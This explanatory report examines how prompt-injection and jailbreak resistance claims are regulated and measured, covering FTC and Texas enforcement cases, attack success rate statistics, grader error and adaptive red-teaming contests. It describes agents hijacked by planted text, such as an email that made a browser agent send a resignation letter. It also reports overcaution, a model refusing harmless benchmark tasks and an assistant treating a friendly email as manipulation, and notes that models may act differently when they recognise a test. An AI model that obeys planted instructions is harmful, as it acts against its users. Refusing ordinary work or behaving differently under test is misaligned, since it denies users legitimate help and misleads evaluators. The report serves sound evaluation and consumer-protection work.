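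In 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security tested 12 systems that check a face without asking the user to do anything. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, only one met the threshold for missed attacks, and it missed 1.7% of attacks.

Some of this would apply to prompt injection. A laboratory could limit an attacker's time and experience, report how often the product blocks harmless text, and name the version it tested. Limits on the cost of materials would be useless, because planted text costs nothing to write or change. Neither field has a complete list of attacks. Ngan and colleagues describe the possible spoofs as open-ended and say that their number and type depend partly on "the effort and ingenuity of the attacker".

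Experts in spoofing have agreed on a way to test despite this, but experts in prompt injection have not. If the FTC imposed the IntelliVision order on a filter company, the company might struggle to find any test that satisfied the last condition. On a strict reading, it would have to stop making claims about effectiveness. The FTC would more likely accept a carefully documented test for a narrow claim, but no case has established this.

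### Workado and a borrowed accuracy figure

Workado sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. From November 2022 until June 2024, it advertised the tool on its website as either 98% or 98.3% accurate, and for part of that time it charged $49 a month for unlimited use. It promoted the tool mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing.

According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had not built the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it to recognise academic writing, using research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They also tested it on non-academic text and published the much worse results. Workado relied only on the academic result and did no testing of its own on the kind of text its customers submitted.

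On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5% across human and AI-written samples. It correctly identified 53.2% of the AI-written ones. When the FTC announced the case, it described 53% as the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, which confuses the two measures. A tool can miss nearly half of all AI-written text and still have an accuracy well above 53% if it rarely flags human writing. Both figures are far below 98%, so the error doesn't affect the case against Workado.

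A filter company should be careful with the word "accuracy". Suppose it tests its filter on a thousand emails, ten of which contain planted instructions. A filter that blocks nothing would classify 990 emails correctly and be 99% accurate. Buyers need to know separately what share of attacks the filter misses and how much harmless text it blocks.

Workado's mistake would be easy to repeat in AI security. A company that builds an email agent on another developer's model could copy a figure for resistance to prompt injection from the developer's system card, even if the developer had measured it in a coding tool. The figure could be accurate for the coding tool, but the company would have no evidence about its own agent, which may connect the model to different tools, use different instructions and lack the developer's safeguards.

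The FTC's final order against Workado, issued in August 2025, requires the company to have sufficient evidence when it first makes a claim about how well it detects AI-written material, and again "each time such representation is made thereafter". The evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and "timeliness". The FTC's 1984 policy statement left open what happens when good evidence goes out of date. Under this order, Workado cannot leave an old figure on its website indefinitely. A similar order against a filter company would require the company to reconsider its figure when it updated the filter or when somebody published a new attack.

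Workado must also keep its test data and records of how it chose its methods, how it avoided testing the model on its training data, and why the test data suits the product's expected uses. The last record is the most valuable for security claims, because the seller has to write down who it expects to attack the product and where.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tools to independent testers. The agency declined, replying that substantiation "can include independent testing" but that the order already adequately addressed the conduct in the complaint. A vendor may therefore rely on its own tests if they are good enough. This saves small companies some money, but the seller keeps most of the control over the evidence, and customers have no right to see it.

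### Evolv's scanners and the cost of false alarms

Evolv sells security scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had deceptively advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items such as laptops. Evolv had also told customers that the scanners would cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners.

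In October 2022, an Evolv scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials responded by making the system more sensitive, which the agency said led to a "50% false alarm rate". Evolv later introduced a setting meant to catch more knives, but acknowledged that it would still miss some, would cause more false alarms and might require more staff.

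Evolv had promised several qualities at once, and its scanners fell short of that in schools. A scanner can detect every weapon by stopping everybody, but stopping fewer people to reduce false alarms means it can miss weapons. Injection filters have the same trade-off. If a company reported a 99% block rate from one setting and a low false alarm rate from another, customers could not get both results at the same setting.

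Evolv also insisted that it sold a "weapons detection" system, not a metal detector. According to a passage of the complaint quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detected only metal objects. Similarly, a vendor might say its filter detects prompt injection when the filter looks for suspicious wording. That description would be fair only if attacks could be reliably recognized by their wording.

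In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC: Evolv Oversold Abilities of AI-Powered Weapon Detector*, Evolv said it was "pleased that the FTC did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology" and argued that the agency's concern was with its marketing. That is a reasonable description of the case but not much of a defence, because a scanner can be useful and still fall short of its advertisements.

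A court entered the agreed order in December 2024, with no admission by Evolv. The order's terms, set out in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), require Evolv to have competent and reliable evidence for claims about how well its products work and for claims about "testing, or the results of any testing". The second requirement covers a vendor that describes a real test too favorably.

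Some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them. Schools could not cancel if they had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before signing, had bought 15 or more, or had added more after using the first ones for over 45 days. The FTC presumably thought these schools had seen for themselves what they were buying.

That is sensible for false alarms, which a school would notice on the first morning. A trial is much less useful for detecting missed weapons, since most people who walk through a school's scanner don't carry any. A company that tries an email agent for a month learns whether the agent is convenient, but learns little about its resistance to attack unless the company pays somebody to attack it.

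### Pieces Technologies and the meaning of a rate

State officials can bring similar cases. In September 2024 Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals had given Pieces patient data. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is something an AI makes up, such as a drug that the patient never took.

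The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had stated the rate accurately. No court decided who was right. The public documents do not show what rate a better test would have found, so this case is weaker evidence of exaggeration than Workado's, where the students had published the figures.

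A company can lower its rate of "severe" mistakes without improving its product by classing more mistakes as minor. The settlement addresses this by requiring Pieces, if it advertises such a measurement, either to disclose what the measurement means and how the company calculated it, or to have an independent auditor assess the product.

An attack success rate has the same weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as success. If an email agent starts to follow a planted instruction but asks its user before sending anything, one tester may record a successful attack and another a successful defence. The Texas remedy would give buyers the definition, whereas the FTC's orders against IntelliVision and Workado let the companies keep it in their files.

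### Enforcement up to December 2026

The FTC continued to pursue these claims after a change of administration. It brought the IntelliVision case under Lina Khan, a Democrat, and completed the Workado case under Ferguson, a Republican. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) predicted that close scrutiny of AI performance claims would continue, and noted that the standards of evidence for them were still developing.

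As in the Henry Schein case, most of the buyers were organisations. IntelliVision sold to manufacturers and other large customers, Evolv to institutions and Pieces to hospitals. The FTC has also acted against CMG, a media company that sells marketing services to other businesses. Professional buyers cannot check a figure any better than consumers can if the seller does not disclose the test.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to explain how the ban on deceptive practices applies to AI models, and when it overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful output. Critics of that order objected that an agency can't set aside state law by announcing a policy. The objection is reasonable, since policy statements describe how an agency intends to use its powers and do not bind courts. Cases like the one against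 Pieces should be able to continue either way, because a state that sues a company over a false block rate is not asking it to alter any model's output.

Press reports also describe an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers, with demands for documents that include marketing materials. An investigation does not establish wrongdoing, and many end without a case. A request for marketing materials would not show that the FTC doubts the companies' security claims, because it needs to see the advertising in almost any inquiry into deception. The FTC can also demand records of the tests behind a claim. If it did, it could compare a developer's red-team results with its advertising, which customers and competitors cannot easily do.

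As of December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have publicly ruled on whether a claim of resistance to prompt injection or jailbreaks was deceptive. The nearest precedent, the IntelliVision case, ended in a settlement that binds only IntelliVision. A vendor accused of an unsupported claim could still argue in court that its tests were as good as the field allowed. That defence would be weak for "cannot be jailbroken", because the vendor chose a claim that no test could support. It would be stronger for a measured rate such as "blocks 99% of prompt injections", and the judge would then have to decide what such a test can prove.

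## What an attack success rate shows and how large a test must be

A company that advertises that its product "blocks 99% of prompt injections" is claiming an attack success rate of 1%. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Two honest testers can report very different rates for the same product because each must decide what to count.

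### What the percentage counts

To interpret an attack success rate, a reader needs to know which attacks the tester used, which version of the product they attacked, which safeguards were active, what the attacks were meant to achieve and who decided whether an attempt succeeded.

The choice of attacks alone can produce a perfect score. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports tests of an agent with several different defences and with none. On a selection of existing test cases, no attack succeeded in any configuration, because the underlying model was recent enough to resist them unaided. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. A vendor that ran only the old cases could have credited its defence with a result the model achieved without it.

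A test can also include requests that are not clearly harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published jailbreak study. They judged that answering one would clearly break the AI company's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were harmless. A model that helpfully answered all ten would still have a 100% attack success rate.

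Testers also define a successful attack differently. In 34 of the 41 scenarios in the public contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer hid it from the user. An agent that sent its user's files to a stranger and then told the user would have counted as resisting the attack. That definition suits a study of hidden attacks, but most buyers would say the attack had succeeded.

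The same contest shows how much the denominator matters. Participants could see how the agent responded to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was therefore 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Either figure is defensible, but a seller who picks the denominator after seeing the results can cut its reported rate by three quarters.

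*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) explains that a common version of the attack success rate counts goals rather than attempts, and treats a goal as achieved if any attempt at it succeeds. If a tester makes 100 attempts at each of ten goals, and succeeds exactly once at five of them and never at the others, the success rate is 0.5% of attempts but 50% of goals.

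### One attempt or many

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects another. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
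| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On these assumptions, a filter that really does block 99% of attempts will probably let through an attacker who can try a hundred times.

However, real attempts are not independent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test in which staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% with a single attempt to 80% with 25 attempts at each task. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded.

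The likely explanation is that some tasks were much harder than others. Suppose two products each let through 10% of single attempts at 100 different goals. In the first, every attempt has a 10% chance of success, so an attacker who tries each goal 25 times will achieve about 93 of them. In the second, attacks always succeed on ten goals and never on the other ninety, so the attacker will achieve only ten, however many times they try. A test with one attempt per goal gives 10% for both products, so only repeated attempts can tell them apart.

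Most products are probably somewhere in between. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) shows that the formula holds when the attacker pursues a new, randomly chosen goal on each attempt. When an attacker keeps trying the same goal, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks much more slowly. For example, if the chance of success per try were spread evenly between 0% and 100% across goals, the attacker would still not have achieved about 9% of them after ten tries each, compared with only 0.1% if every goal had a 50% chance.

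Attempts can also affect each other. Attackers who learn from their failures may do better than the formula predicts, while a service that suspends suspicious accounts may stop them early.

Still, a single refusal is weak evidence. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open model, without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, their strictest automated grader found no harmful answers. With 100 answers per request, it found at least one for half of the requests. From their own informal reading, the researchers put the figure at 42%.

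### When no attack succeeds

A vendor's test could record no successful attacks by luck, so that result doesn't establish a rate of zero. Statisticians take the highest plausible true rate, p, to be the one at which a test of n independent attacks would have only a 5% chance of recording no successes. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a value close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

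If no attack in a test succeeds, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attacks (the "rule of three"). A test with no successes in 300 attacks therefore supports a claim of "under 1%". A claim of "under 0.1%" needs about 3,000 attacks without a success.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find no cases of a side effect to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A buyer of an injection filter should likewise ask how hard the testers tried to get past it.

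Even a few successes make the required test larger. To support a claim of "under 1%", a vendor needs about 475 attacks if one succeeds and about 630 if two succeed. If 3 attacks in 300 succeed, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3% to 2.9%. The vendor could truthfully say that its filter stopped 99% of the attacks in the test, but the filter might stop only 97% of similar attacks in future.

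*NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that help run computer networks, is a good model for reporting a zero. One defence allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios, and the paper reports an upper limit of 1.58% with that result. Its method is slightly more cautious than the rule of three, which would give 1.25%. The paper also describes the result as an estimate for the sample it tested.

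The rule of three accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the test attacks are a random sample of the attacks the product will face, but nobody can draw such a sample because attackers will invent some of those attacks later. If none of 3,000 variations on known attacks succeeds, the result supports a claimed success rate of "under 0.1%" for attacks of those kinds but provides little evidence about others.

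### Many tries on a few scenarios

Suppose a vendor runs 300 attacks in each of ten scenarios, and all 3,000 fail. Attacks in the same scenario tend to have the same result, so the later ones in each scenario add little information.

Statisticians estimate how many independent attempts such a test is equivalent to by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of attempts per scenario and r measures how alike the results within a scenario are. An r of 0 means they are no more alike than results from different scenarios, and an r of 1 means they are identical. If r is 0.1, the vendor's 3,000 attempts are equivalent to about 97, and the upper limit is about 3% rather than 0.1%. With the same r, ten attempts in each of 300 scenarios would have been equivalent to about 1,580, and the limit would have been about 0.2%.

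A vendor cannot estimate r from a test in which every attack failed. Without earlier results to estimate it from, the cautious choice is to count each scenario once. Ten scenarios with no successful attacks then rule out only success rates above about 26%.

Ignoring this problem can make a result look far too precise. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing model evaluations, cites earlier work in which margins of error that allowed for repeated sampling were more than three times as wide as the usual ones. A margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent trials, so a margin three times as wide means that the test had effectively a ninth as many independent trials as it appeared to have.

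NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of test questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population have larger margins of error because they must account for which questions happened to be in the test. A vendor that wants to claim something about the wider population, such as "blocks 99% of prompt injections", should spend its budget on more scenarios before more attempts at each one.

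### From a rate to a number of victims

Suppose ten million people use an email agent and one in a hundred of them receives a planted instruction each day. The agent then faces 100,000 attacks a day. An attack success rate of 1% would mean 1,000 successful attacks a day, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 a day, or more than 36,000 a year. Even a test in which 3,000 independent attacks all failed could not rule out a rate of 0.1%.

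The successful attacks would probably come in clusters. All ten million users rely on the same model, so a text that fools the agent once may well fool it again in thousands of other inboxes. The product could go months without an incident and then have thousands in one day.

An average rate also mixes trivial attacks with serious ones. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files. The theft succeeded less often than most of the other tasks but would do far more damage. A vendor could lower its average by adding harmless goals that its product resists easily, so buyers need separate results for the goals that matter to them.

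### Who decides that an attack succeeded

People can read a few hundred responses carefully, but not hundreds of thousands. Testers therefore often use a program or another AI model as a grader.

If a grader misses one success in five, a true rate of 10% becomes a measured rate of 8%. A grader can also count failed attacks as successes. If it does this with 5% of failures, the same product's measured rate rises to 12.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a general formula, which for attack tests becomes:

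measured rate = (true rate × share of successes caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures miscounted)

For a very resistant product, nearly all the error in the measured attack success rate comes from failed attacks that the grader counts as successes. With the same grader, a true rate of 0.5% would appear as about 5.4%. A vendor with a good product therefore has a strong reason to correct these errors, but no commercial reason to look for successful attacks that the grader missed.

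Testers can correct a measured success rate if they know how often the grader errs, which they can estimate by having people label a sample of the responses. The method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) starts with the measured rate and subtracts the share of failed attacks that the grader counts as successes. It then divides the result by the share of successful attacks that the grader counts correctly minus that same share of miscounted failures. In the example, (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) gives the true rate of 10%. The accuracy of the correction depends on the quality of the labelled sample.

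Missed successes also weaken a clean result. If the grader misses one success in five, finding none in 300 attacks supports only "under 1.25%".

Actual graders can be much worse than this. Gao (2026) compared four graders with human judgments of 596 responses in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*. A grader built for the purpose caught 97% of the harmful responses, though about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. The other three, all general-purpose models, caught between 6% and 65%. With the worst of them, a true attack success rate of 10% would appear as about 0.6%, ignoring any failed attacks wrongly counted as successes. These three models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so the result mainly shows how badly an unchecked grader can fail.

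*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) tested several widely used graders against 6,642 human-checked labels and found that they did only slightly better than chance. Attacks often distort a model's writing, so its responses look unlike the examples on which developers validated the graders. People labelled only responses that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, which probably made the sample unusually difficult. But the study also shows that any grader's errors accumulate over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes and a tester makes 100 attempts at each goal, the k-attempt formula implies that the grader will record at least one false success for 63% of the goals.

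Graders sometimes give different results because they use different definitions of success. Nguyen and colleagues graded one set of 150 cases in several ways. A program that counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success gave an attack success rate of 96.0%. A model that also assessed whether the response was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. Many of the responses neither refused the request nor answered it.

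*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI bodies, recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do and expressly excludes red teaming. This check seems even more important in red teaming, since attacks may produce responses unlike any graded before.

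### Blocked legitimate requests

A filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without the share of legitimate work the product still allows. *The Devil is in the Context* reports two defences that each had an attack success rate of 7.5%, but the agent completed 40% of its useful tasks with one and 90% with the other. With the defence that had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, the agent completed only 27.5% of those tasks.

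A filter with a low error rate can still block many legitimate messages, because most of what an agent reads is harmless. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 emails, ten of which contain planted instructions. A filter that stops 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 2% of ordinary emails will stop about ten attacks and about 200 legitimate emails. Users may get tired of searching for missing mail and switch the filter off, which would leave them unprotected.

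Both rates must come from the same settings, as with Evolv's scanners. *NetInjectBench* measures both rates by separately counting the safe and useful actions that each defence blocked.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft say that a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each test measures its quantity accurately.

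One of their examples fails the first condition. A published study reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one, and concluded that the new attack was more effective. But the researchers judged a single response per goal for the older attack and the most promising of 392 responses per goal for the new one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, and the responses are independent, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. The comparison therefore could not show whether the new attack was better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

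A vendor could mislead buyers in the same way by allowing one attempt per goal against its own product and a hundred against each rival's.

Rates can fail the second condition even when both tests use the same grader. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true attack success rate of 50% and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. This would happen if it counted 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. The second system would look less secure only because the grader was more likely to label its responses harmful.

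A vendor therefore needs to test every product against the same goals before claiming that its agent is "harder to attack than any rival", since one set of goals may be harder than another. Attackers also need the same number of attempts, time, skill and information for each product. The contest organisers hid the models' names and varied their order to stop participants from favouring particular targets, but participants still spread their effort unevenly, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

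The settings must also match, including the safeguards, but identical settings may not reflect the products people buy. The contest organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning in ten of the 13 models, to be fair to models without it. That helps to compare models, but customers may leave the reasoning on. A vendor comparing products should probably test each one as it is normally sold and disclose the settings.

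To compare its product with others, a vendor needs to define success the same way for every product, check the grader's errors on each one, and give margins of error. Suppose 6 of 300 independent attacks succeed against the vendor's agent and 12 of 300 against a rival's. The rates are 2% and 4%, but the difference of two percentage points has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. The agents may be equally resistant, so these results don't support advertising "half as many successful attacks". To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the vendor would need about 1,100 attacks on each agent. It could often use fewer by running identical attacks on both and analysing the cases where the results differ.

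A clear difference between two systems on one set of attacks may not hold in general. NIST found pairs of models whose scores differed significantly on a fixed set of questions, but not when it treated those questions as a sample from a wider population of similar ones.

### What a test report must state

Official guidance does not yet cover all of this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on running and reporting automated tests in January 2026, but following it is voluntary, and the draft deals only with that type of test. Before a vendor advertises a percentage, its test report should state:

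- the product's exact version, the test dates, the settings and the active safeguards
- the surface, such as email or a browser, and the tools and data the agent could reach
- who the attackers were, what they knew and controlled, how long they had, and whether they could change their approach in response to the product
- where the attacks came from, and whether the vendor had used them to build or adjust the product
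- the attackers' goals, how the testers chose them, and separate results for the most harmful ones
- what counted as a success, including how the testers treated partial successes
- who or what judged the results, and how often the judge erred on a sample labelled by people
- the number of scenarios, the number of attempts in each and the rule for stopping
- the number of successes and the total behind each percentage, including any attempts left out
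- the success rate per attempt and, if attackers can try again, within a stated number of attempts
- the margin of error, calculated to allow for repeated tries at the same scenario
- the share of legitimate requests blocked and useful tasks completed at the same settings
- for a comparison, all of this for every product, with an explanation of any differences in how the testers treated them

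## Adaptive attackers, outside testers and guarantees from design

A vendor can report all of this and still make its product look stronger than it is if every attack in the test was already public. The vendor may have trained the product on those attacks or adjusted a filter until it caught them. Real attackers try something else when a known attack fails, so a demanding test includes an adaptive attacker, a tester who changes approach in response to the system's defenses.

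### What a fixed list of attacks measures

A fixed list of attacks takes little effort to run, and it lets a vendor check that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness. But most of the attacks predate the product, and the vendor may have seen them, so a good result may not show that the system resists other attacks.

The score also depends heavily on which collection of attacks is used. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) ran three public collections against Gemma, a small open model, with no defence added. The attack success rate was 1.0% on the basic version of one collection, 39.5% on another and 53.4% on the third. A vendor that chose the easiest collection could have advertised an undefended model as blocking 99% of prompt injections.

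A list of attacks gets easier to resist as models improve. *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduced the collection behind the 53.4% result, describes its attacks as relatively weak against the latest models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran 949 attack cases against GPT-5.5 without added protection, and none succeeded. They warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's resistance, and that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed.

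They also found that Anthropic's Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in the same benchmark, perhaps because the model associated the test environment with attacks. If so, scores on a well-known benchmark partly reflect whether a model recognises the test. If a model is more suspicious in a benchmark than in a customer's inbox, its score would overstate how well it resists attacks in real use.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original rates may well have been accurate for the attacks used. But a seller who tests only against a fixed list of attacks will now find it hard to argue that experts consider that adequate for a broad claim, and expert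 opinion is one of the FTC's six factors.

### The public contest of March 2026

A contest can recruit many adaptive attackers at once. Dziemian and colleagues ran one for three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

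Each model in the contest failed to resist at least one attack, so none of them is immune. For each model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts until the end. The attackers therefore showed no sign of running out of ideas, and a longer contest would probably have produced more successes.

A model with a low average attack success rate can still fail in many scenarios. The organisers' results for individual models cover 37 scenarios, excluding four from a preliminary round. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Success rates also varied by type of agent. Across all models, 4.8% of attempts succeeded against agents using tools such as email, 3.1% against agents operating a computer screen and 2.5% against coding agents. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a screen, nearly double the rate when it used other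 tools.

The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 fell to 2.5% of them, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL, an open model. The 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus. A list of attacks collected from weak models is therefore an easy test for a strong one, so a buyer should ask which models the attacks originally worked on.

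Customers cannot use the contest to predict how often attacks on their own agents will succeed. The organisers warn against reading the attack success rates as measures of security in real use, because participants spread their effort unevenly. The ranking is more reliable, since between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models and the order stayed largely stable throughout. The gap between 0.5% and 8.5% probably reflects a real difference between the models under these conditions, but the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% is much weaker evidence of one.

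The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which the contest did not test. The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models so that it could improve those models. This helps security, but the attacks then become another list of known ones. To keep the test difficult, the organisers held back some attacks and planned to run new contests every quarter.

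### A challenge that nobody won

Willison (2026) described a challenge with the opposite result. Fernando Irarrázaval, a programmer, invited the public to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal secrets stored on a test system. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had a short set of rules, such as never to disclose passwords in response to anything in an email. About 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts, and nobody obtained the secrets. The attempts cost Irarrázaval $500 in model usage and got his Google account suspended.

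Willison saw this as a sign that developers' training against such attacks is working. He still advised against using an agent where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack could succeed even after 6,000 failed attempts.

The contest supports his caution. Claude Opus 4.5 withstood every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios, but at least one attack succeeded in each of the other 13. A challenge with one assistant and one goal could easily have resembled one of the 24. If the 6,000 attempts had been independent and representative, they would have ruled out a success rate above about 0.05%, but they all had the same target.

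Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, points out that a patient attacker who exchanges twenty emails with the assistant is more dangerous than one who sends twenty variations at once. He also thinks that a weaker model might have failed. His assistant's caution could make it tiring to deal with. When somebody emailed it a screenshot, it replied that congratulating it on its Hacker News ranking "could be an attempt to build rapport".

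### A claim limited to what was tested

*RAISED* is a good example of a limited claim. The method trains a model to respond to material containing planted text as if that text were absent. In one collection, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.5% against the undefended model to 1.0% after training. The share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell only from 84.5% to 83.5%.

Dhouib and colleagues claim this resistance only against static attacks, which are chosen without reference to the defended model. They also tried an adaptive attack, using an existing automated tool, but in most cases the tool had no partial success to build on and so could not improve its attempts. They left open whether the defence resists adaptive attacks, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

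An adaptive test in which no attack succeeds is informative only if the tester was capable of breaking a vulnerable system. A vendor can support this by showing that the same tester, with the same budget, broke a comparable product or an earlier version.

The paper states this limit in its body and an appendix, but its abstract says only that the method substantially reduces the success of prompt injections. Researchers know to look for such limits, but people reading a product page may not. A vendor using this method would need to put the limit beside the number, for example: "Our product stopped 99% of attacks from a published collection, but we have not tested it against attackers who adapt to it."

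### Who does the testing

Vendors can have their own staff test a system, hire a testing firm, offer rewards for successful attacks (a bug bounty) or work with a government institute. These testers differ in how independent they are, what they can see and what they gain from finding a weakness.

| Tester | Independence from the seller | Access | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | None | Potentially everything, including the model's hidden reasoning | To find weaknesses, but not to publicise them |
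| Paid firm | Partial, since the seller chooses and pays it | Whatever the contract allows | To find something worth the fee without losing the client |
| Bug bounty | The attackers are independent, but the seller sets the rules | Usually the same as a customer's | To find any attack that earns a reward |
| Government institute | Financial independence, but it may need the seller's cooperation | Sometimes includes unreleased models | To protect the public while keeping that cooperation |

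The testers who are least independent of the vendor may be the most effective. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a program that the company trained to attack its browser agent. The program has access to the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders, and it found kinds of attack that neither the company's human testers nor outside researchers had reported. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the inbox caused it to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

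OpenAI's post gives no attack success rate, so readers can't tell how often such attacks worked before or after the resulting update. The company didn't have to include one. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* notes that developers' own safety research follows no common standard of quality or consistency.

Outsiders can help by using methods that the developer did not choose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says this can show whether a conclusion about safety holds up under a different kind of test. But outsiders have interests too, and a company that sells protection gains when people think agents are vulnerable. Gray Swan, which organised the March 2026 contest, sells automated testing and protective software, and its announcement of the results, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), ends by inviting readers to book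 a demonstration. A firm that a vendor has hired to test its product may instead gain from a good result, which the vendor can advertise.

The contest's sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and some of the developers whose models it tested, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, which is a reason to read the ranking with care. But every model failed at least sometimes, so sponsorship plainly did not secure a clean result for any developer.

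Bounties give outsiders the clearest reason to succeed, since they pay nothing for failure. That also makes an unclaimed bounty hard to interpret, because the product may be strong or the reward may be too small to attract skilled people. The vendor can't calculate a success rate unless it also records failed attempts, so bounties are better for finding weaknesses than for supporting a claim that the system blocks a certain percentage of attacks.

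The AI Security Institute has tested safeguards before and after release, including those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under its principles, developers should state their requirements, list their safeguards, carry out repeated assessments, and finally explain in writing why the safeguards meet the requirements. The list should include any safeguards that keep dangerous users away or keep the other safeguards effective over time. Third parties should either produce the evidence or assess it. The institute also sees value in showing the justification to outside critics and publishing a version of it, redacted if necessary.

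The principles concern misuse by users, but a seller could follow the same steps for prompt injection. Their main advantage is that the seller commits to a requirement before seeing the results. Their weakness is that the developer still makes the final judgment and doesn't have to act on the criticism.

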